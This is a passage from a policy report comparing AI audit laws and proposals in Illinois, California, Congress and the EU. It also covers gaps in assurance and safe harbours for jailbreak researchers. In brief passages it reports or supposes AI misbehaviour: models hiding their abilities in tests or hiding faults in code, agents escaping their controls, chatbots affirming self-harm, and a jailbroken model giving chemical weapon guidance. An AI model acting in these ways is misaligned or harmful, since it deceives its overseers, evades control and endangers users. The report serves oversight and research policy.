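The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether a company's thresholds are strict enough, or whether a model is safe to release. It also does not clearly require anyone outside the company to test the models. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the report that accompanies a new model must summarise how far they were involved. A company could probably comply by disclosing that third parties were hardly involved.

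Still, compliance audits are practical because an auditor can establish from records whether a promised test took place, even though experts disagree about how to test a model for deception. Outsiders have had little way to find out whether frontier developers keep their safety promises, so even this limited check would give them new information. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, sees the Act as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended.

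### Conflicts of interest, access and publication

Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result.

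The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not limit how many years a firm can audit the same company or how much of the firm's revenue can come from that company, and it does not require a waiting period before staff move between the two. It requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which might fill some of these gaps, but the profession has not settled which standards apply to frontier AI. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had stricter rules on rotation and still reported falsely.

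The rules on access are stronger. The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, it can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Without notes, an auditor may find it hard to defend a disputed finding later. The company and the auditor may also disagree about what is reasonably necessary. Cooley advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, before their first audit.

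The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows.

State officials also get the redacted copy. The statute allows redactions even when officials ask for access, although Cooley's summary says that the company must provide "the audit report" to the state. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The Act should have given officials a clear right to the full text, because a regulator cannot tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or a failure.

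Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish required information, making misleading statements and companies breaking their own frameworks. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at AAL-2 to cost roughly the same amount, so a company might lose no money the first time it skipped one. Bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine. A bad audit does not itself stop a company from releasing a model, and people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act.

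### California regulates the auditors

California passed two connected laws on 9 September 2026. One creates an optional mark for expert assessors, and the other will require some auditors to register. Neither requires an AI company to have an audit.

Under the first law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Reports differ on who will award the mark because legislators changed the bill several times. Early drafts gave a similar job to the Attorney General. By July 2026, a State Assembly analysis described a new standards commission that would set the criteria, but the enacted law has no such commission.

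The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements. Assessors can then apply for designation as an IVO, setting out their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

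The agency will therefore set standards for assessors, not for the safety of models. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Involving these engineers makes sense because few other people know how frontier models work, but their employers would benefit from criteria that made audits easier.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 instead defined it as an audit of the AI system itself, to check whether it met minimum legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.

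AB 1405's registration requirement applies to auditors who assess controls required by state law. If a state law required employers to have a procedure for checking their hiring tools, an auditor who examined that procedure for compliance would have to register. METR would probably not have to register to test whether a model can work unaided for days, because that test does not assess such controls. The Transparency Coalition's description of AB 1405 as banning unregistered people from conducting AI audits is therefore too broad.

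Registered auditors have to follow several rules:

- They must not audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- They must not assign someone to an audit who had a significant role in its subject matter at the client during the previous 12 months.
- People working on an audit must not seek or accept a job with the client while it continues.
- Each report must disclose what the auditor could not examine, including important gaps in access.

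An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Without that ban, an auditor who wants a well-paid job at an AI company can apply to the client as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

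The auditor must give the report to the client, but neither law requires the client to publish it. The register will help buyers find out who an auditor is, what standards it uses and which certifications it has. Anyone will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. But the law does not require anyone to examine auditors' competence before they register, so a registration number is not proof of skill.

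California also dropped a plan to give certified companies stronger legal protection. In early drafts of SB 813, certification gave a developer a defence against claims that its AI had injured someone. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This partly addresses the concern that lenient audits might protect companies in court.

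Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California had taken the first step towards requiring audits, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The register may have little work to regulate until another law requires covered audits or companies choose to buy them.

### Virginia and Massachusetts

A Virginia law, HB 797, requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition supports third-party audits and gave evidence on the California laws, so its forecast may be too optimistic.

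A Massachusetts provision on auditing frontier AI imposes no duties yet, because legislators have not agreed on it. They have until 5 January 2027 to do so.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026.

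The FRONTIER Act would ask assessors to judge more than Illinois does. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain an IVO to continually assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In the example of the 200 biology questions, the IVO would need to consider whether the questions and the limit of 40 correct answers were good enough. This is much closer to what the public wants to know, but it requires agreement on what level of risk is acceptable.

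The federal government would license and oversee the IVOs. According to PolicyRisk, applicants would have to show that they are technically qualified and independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences for serious misrepresentation or loss of independence. Continuing assessment would apply to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months. This threshold is far higher than Illinois's, although the sponsors' summary also mentions independent audits among the bill's tiered requirements.

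The penalties could also be much larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect consumers and children. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that the House had sent the bill to two committees and taken no further action.

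### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine frontier developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

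The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that they could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Gujarat's market for cheap pollution audits supports his prediction. It also suggests that the FRONTIER Act's licences would not be enough by themselves, since a licensed IVO may still fear losing its client.

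Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to its judgement or to the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

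Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including the audit requirement in Illinois. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had supported openly since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft.

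There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since an administration could use emergency powers to punish a company it disliked. Hashim notes that Anthropic itself had been a target of the executive branch. But that risk doesn't justify asking a judge to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from releasing it, nor does it explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, failures to contain models, and AI that automates AI research.

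Senators have also worked on a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put an agreement on hold, according to a report from unnamed sources relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

For now, federal policy rests on the voluntary White House accord. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing its deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor its models, and Stan reports that board reviews are to begin in January. The accord probably does not exempt a company from the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own audit only if that document requires equivalent audits.

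### Should federal law replace state law?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one set of national rules. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it was aimed at only a handful of companies. A single national audit could also use the few qualified assessors better than several state audits of the same models.

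Critics worry that Congress would remove state protections and then fail to update its own. The FRONTIER Act developed from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides state laws. Discussing Anthropic's draft, Nat Purser of AVERI argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

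CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that those that passed mostly required what companies already did. Illinois went further a month later by requiring audits, but companies there still write the frameworks that auditors will check.

The FRONTIER Act would be a better audit law than Illinois's if regulators enforced it well, because its assessors would judge whether safeguards are adequate. But Congress could leave state audits in force until licensed IVOs had started work, to avoid a gap if the federal rules were late.

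### Where Europe lets companies assess themselves

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates some uses of AI as "high-risk" and has separate rules for general-purpose models. As Cooley notes, makers of high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. But in many cases they carry out the check themselves.

A hiring tool is a high-risk system under the AI Act. Its maker must manage risks, keep technical documents and arrange for human oversight, then assess its own compliance and sign a declaration. The Act does not require an outside auditor. New York City requires one, but the audits cover only a narrow set of figures.

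Outside bodies have a larger role in two areas. Makers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance by their faces, need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied recognised European standards. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, is assessed under those laws. Many medical devices therefore need approval before sale from a "notified body", an organisation authorised by a national government to assess products.

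Europe is delaying even the self-assessments. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. Job applicants will wait longer for protection that will depend heavily on employers' AI suppliers assessing themselves honestly.

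### When Europe calls for outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests designed to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation, and general-purpose models do not need a certificate before release.

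Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories agree to test their models for these dangers and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too, which goes further than auditing whether a company followed its framework.

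A company does not need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests of ability, create no materially different dangers and have no other known feature likely to increase the risk. This exemption saves effort on small updates. But the company itself makes the initial comparison, and a model that hid its abilities in the tests could wrongly qualify.

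The other exemption applies when the company looks early enough for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. Searches could fail often because qualified evaluators are scarce, but they could also fail because a company offered too little money or demanded too much secrecy. A company that uses this exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

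These exemptions remove only the need for outside evaluators, so a company that relies on one must still have its own staff evaluate the model. It must also explain in a report to the Commission's AI Office why it used no outside evaluators. This helps guard against the silence that made New York's law so hard to enforce, although the public may not see the full explanation.

Signatories agree that, after release, they will give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including the models' written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. This is deeper than ordinary black-box access and may reveal dangers that a short test before release missed.

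Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can propose another way to show that it does.

The rules for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

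The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand the access needed. The company does not choose its assessor for these evaluations, which removes the main conflict of interest in the American laws. Britain still relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily with its AI Security Institute.

In early December, Newsquawk relayed reports that Anthropic and OpenAI faced formal EU investigations over AI agents that had escaped their controls. If the Commission uses its power to appoint its own experts in these cases, their findings could show how well a public authority can examine a frontier developer.

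### The measures compared

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Is outside assessment compulsory? | What the assessor judges | Who approves the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework, and internal controls | Nobody; the company chooses, within rules on competence and conflicts |
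| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; IVO criteria due by January 2028 and the register by January 2029 | No | For covered audits, the controls needed to comply with state law | A state agency registers auditors and can designate some as IVOs |
| Virginia's HB 797 | Law ordering a study | No | Not yet decided | The study will recommend how to license IVOs |
| Massachusetts provision | Legislators have until 5 January 2027 to agree | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
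| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Yes, continuously for the largest developers | Whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | The federal government, through a licence |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft, under revision | Yes, periodically | Catastrophic risk from the company's models and practices | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
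| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | No, though six companies have promised it | Model safety, with no agreed standard | Nobody |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | Whether the system meets legal requirements | National governments authorise notified bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | In use by companies that signed it | Signatories agree to it, with two exemptions | Systemic risks from the model | The company, using the Code's criteria |

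## Which systems, harms and companies go unexamined?

The yearly audits in Illinois will cover only the largest frontier developers, and only catastrophic risks. Voluntary assessment leaves gaps too, because companies decide whether to take part and evaluators study what interests them or what someone will pay for. Models used only in-house and ordinary products built on a well-tested model get little outside attention. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, fall outside nearly everyone's remit.

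### In-house models and downloadable models

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release, by which time the company's staff may already have used it for weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. OpenAI indicated that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

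Suppose engineers use a new model to write code for eight weeks, and an outside team tests it in the last two. If the team discovers that the model hides faults in code, the company has to search eight weeks of work for them. A rule that requires tests before release does not help if the company never releases the model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype. Transluce can now examine at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but may not publish what it finds.

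Anyone can study a model with downloadable weights in depth and without permission, but nobody is obliged to. An audit of the original model also reveals little about the altered copies that users make. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all release models with downloadable weights. In the documents for their latest models, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for scheming, manipulation or the ability to automate AI research. The companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

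Governments and academics can evaluate models themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but they tend to choose famous ones. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that outside evaluators concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and largely overlooked less popular models. The study's method of finding models favoured well-known ones, which may exaggerate the pattern.

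### Companies that do not take part

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai received an F for risk assessment in the index, and none had published a safety framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond to the questionnaire the institute sent every company, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The seven expert reviewers relied on public evidence and the answers to the questionnaire, so a company that runs good internal tests but keeps them secret could still get a poor grade. But a buyer has no more reason to trust that company than one that does not test. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its choice of 37 indicators reflects that aim.

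The reviewers found that almost none of the companies, even those with better grades, had obtained a genuinely independent review of their safety evaluations. No company had run a "human uplift trial" on the model the index examined. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, for example in planning a dangerous biology experiment.

### Products built on tested models

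A hospital that buys a transcription tool needs to know whether the tool works in its own clinics. Partnership on AI and Resaro describe a tool that developers tested on studio-quality recordings. In use, it would have to transcribe speech with accents, background noise and interrupted sentences. Even an excellent audit of the language model inside the tool would not show how often the tool wrote down the wrong dose.

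They compare this with buying a car, where a dealer who refused to give the stopping distance would lose the sale. AI vendors can withhold comparable evidence without losing business because buyers have no standard figures to ask for.

The gap is wider in countries with fewer assessors. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) notes that developing countries differ widely in languages, values and risks, and that the necessary skills are often scarce. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists discoveries by outside researchers, including weaknesses related to languages with little training data. An assessor who tested a chatbot's refusals only in English could miss these weaknesses.

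Assessors also do most of their work before a system goes into use. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that assessors told a workshop in Glasgow that clients request monitoring after release less than any other service. This is especially worrying for agents that book, buy or edit things on a user's behalf, since an error in one step may go unnoticed until much later. Some harms also take time to develop, so a two-week test cannot establish how six months of nightly conversations with a chatbot would affect a lonely teenager.

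### Which harms get attention?

Nobody seems to have added up what assessors spend on each kind of harm, but the subjects they choose give a rough idea of where their effort goes. The UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo and Irregular concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. Academics do much of the work on bias and other social effects.

Reuel and colleagues measured how thoroughly developers and outsiders report evaluations of AI models' social effects. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail on each of seven subjects from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

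The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers searched for outside papers on each subject, so a paper they found on bias would naturally describe a bias test in detail, while a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much was reported, not whether the tests were any good. Still, the developers' own averages are low:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Unequal performance between groups | Environmental costs | Privacy |
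|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Developers reported less about bias and environmental impact over time. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that bias is "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Another said that companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Outsiders cannot easily work out the missing figures, because only the developer knows how much computing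 power it used and where.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is not among the seven subjects in the study, and most tests for catastrophic risk do not cover it. Google came closest to covering it in a study with human participants that tested whether Gemini could manipulate people's beliefs, but a chatbot can make someone dependent without changing their opinions. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a relative's suicide. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

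The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover addiction and self-harm, along with everyday failures such as false medical information and faulty code.

### Should catastrophe come first?

Catastrophic risks should arguably be examined first, because a mistake that kills a hundred thousand people cannot be corrected afterwards, whereas a company can, at least in principle, compensate rejected job applicants and repair its hiring tool. Testing whether an AI system gives people help with weapons also requires rare skills and secret information, so ordinary buyers could not arrange it.

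The case for putting present harms first is that they are already happening and assessors can measure many of them. Selection rates, for example, are much easier to check than whether a model has hidden objectives. The people affected often have little influence over the companies, and CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most.

The argument is hard to settle because it depends on the probability of a large AI-assisted attack, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is 1 in 1,000, and better audits would cut it by a tenth. Those audits would save ten lives a year on average (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.1). Auditing medical assistants might save 20, which would make it the better choice. But if the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, the audits to prevent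 attacks would save 100 lives a year.

In practice, testing for catastrophic risk competes with testing for discrimination and error more for political attention than for assessors. Biosecurity experts cannot easily switch to auditing recruitment software, and specialists in employment statistics could not replace them. Developers can reasonably pay for tests of catastrophic risk, and deployers for tests of discrimination and error in their own products. Emotional dependence on chatbots deserves more effort than it gets under either arrangement. The best evidence is in developers' records of how people use chatbots over months, which few assessors have asked to see.

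### Why companies buy too little assurance

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that companies buy independent assurance because of regulation, liability or the expectations of the market, and that demand falls short of what assurance is worth. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises the barriers that the report identifies:

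- Many organisations do not know what could go wrong with their AI.
- Others know the risks but have not heard of independent assurance.
- Rules differ between places and keep changing, so companies wait.
- Developers fear exposing their models and documents.
- Developers already have testing teams of their own.

The cost of tailored tests is another obstacle. It can make sense for a company to delay an audit, because one bought this year might not satisfy next year's law. But if every company waits, assessors get little practice and have few customers to share the cost of developing a test.

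Much of the benefit also goes to people who don't pay for the audit. Suppose an audit of the hiring tool costs $60,000 and would bring its maker $40,000 in extra sales. By exposing a fault, it would also spare applicants $150,000 in lost wages. Society would gain a net $130,000, but the maker would lose $20,000, so it has no commercial reason to buy the audit. Economists call the benefit to applicants an externality. If the maker had to compensate applicants for such losses, it would have a reason to buy the audit.

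At the Glasgow workshop, 52% of participants named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Asked which remedies looked most promising, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, such as incident reports and public registers of AI systems. Many participants work in assurance and would gain customers from a legal requirement, so the poll is better evidence of what the profession wants than of what would work.

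### Can buyers, insurers or investors create demand?

Governments buy a great deal of software and could refuse to buy untested AI. According to Wahl, Partnership on AI wants public buyers to give credit for independent assurance now and require it once the market matures. Brundage and colleagues want particularly strict requirements in health and defence. British police forces obtained independent tests of facial recognition by asking for them, which is some evidence that buyers can bring about testing. But a requirement imposed too early could exclude small suppliers that can't afford an audit.

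Insurance could in theory create steady demand for audits. Insurers would charge less for systems that had passed a good audit, and the savings would persuade more companies to commission one. Partnership on AI thinks this will eventually happen but says insurance is "not a ready-made lever". Insurers need reliable assessments before they can set prices, while assessors hope insurers will bring them customers. Most policies are still "silent" on AI, neither including nor excluding it. Even Wahl, who works for the AI insurance seller Armilla, presents the arrangement as a long-term goal.

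The discounts would also have to be large. If the maker of the hiring tool pays $40,000 a year for insurance, a 15% discount saves it $6,000, which is much less than the $20,000 it would lose on the audit. And insurance mainly covers legal liability, so an insurer has little reason to care about harms that nobody can sue over.

The AI Underwriting Company tries to connect audits and insurance through AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. An auditor checks an agent against the standard, and the company behind the agent can then buy cover. The number of applicants that had to fix a fault before they passed would be better evidence that the standard had changed behaviour than a growing number of certificates, which would not prove it. A comparison of losses at certified and uncertified companies would also be better evidence.

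Investors could make funding depend on an audit, but there is little public sign that they do. Their interest in safety is limited because they profit from a fast launch and can lose no more than they invested, even if an accident does far more harm to other people.

Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that replacing regulation with market incentives would require organisations to create shared definitions and practices. The institute noted that regulations such as the EU's AI Act had supplied some of the incentive so far. Of these drivers, law has the clearest record of making companies commission audits, though New York's experience shows that many may still avoid publishing them.

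### What uninvited researchers add

Academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists fill some of the gaps by testing public products. Because they work on their own initiative, the company does not decide what they examine. They also bring knowledge that a developer's staff may lack. One artist found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

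Outsiders find serious dangers too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported one to xAI, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

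Uninvited researchers can't replace auditors because they usually have only black-box access to released products and choose their own targets. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues observed that most of this research concerned models from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could test Meta's models on their own computers without risking an account suspension, and OpenAI's models were powerful and widely used.

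The same group reported that companies' terms of service discouraged this work, often by banning the behaviour a researcher had to test, such as trying to make a model produce hate speech. To its knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some researchers also feared lawsuits and chose milder subjects or shared their findings only with friends.

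### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

The 2024 paper proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who tested its systems in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any it suspended wrongly.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not have the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The company's promises could not protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

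Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a 2025 follow-up paper that proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected company. A trick that works on one model often works on others, so a report to a single developer may leave the rest exposed.

In July 2026 some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that prepares one report for many recipients. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). FLARE-AI requires only six fields,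 but at launch it could deliver reports directly to just a few organisations.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals:

| Date | What changed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal | The scope remained unclear |
| February 2025 | Stanford researchers reviewed major developers' policies | None gave outside evaluators comprehensive protection |
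| January 2026 | HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research | It helps only where companies adopt it |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, with no confidentiality agreement | It covered one kind of harm and paid nothing |

The February 2025 review is Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). HackerOne (2026) modelled its framework on one it introduced for ordinary software in 2022. CyberScoop reports that the company also meant to build on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier not to prosecute good-faith security research.

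Progress is slower for the most dangerous flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. If a jailbreak involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to gain admission to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers to discuss a flaw without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products.

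The US government suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over the model's hacking abilities, and Anthropic opened its cyber channel afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's more open terms to this outside pressure. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering reports, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. A safe harbour for researchers does not remove that fear.

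### Could protection shelter misuse?

One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Someone who wanted help with a weapon might collect the model's answers and, if caught, say they had been testing its safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Anyone who broke the law, kept a flaw secret from the company or used it to hurt someone would lose protection when a court or reviewer examined the case. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a criminal gains little from a promise not to sue that applies only to people who report what they find.

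That answer is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because suspending an account can stop misuse while it is happening, whereas a later review might come after the person has what they wanted. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell researchers from criminals and offer two solutions. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Or a company could keep its normal controls and give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal.

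Advance approval makes more sense for research on weapons, while appeals should be enough for research on bias, where a wrongly protected account can do much less damage. But requiring approval could exclude capable people with no institution behind them, including the artists and hobbyists who find what professionals miss. They would still need a way to report a dangerous flaw they found by accident. Otherwise, they might post it on social media, where criminals could use it before the company fixed it.
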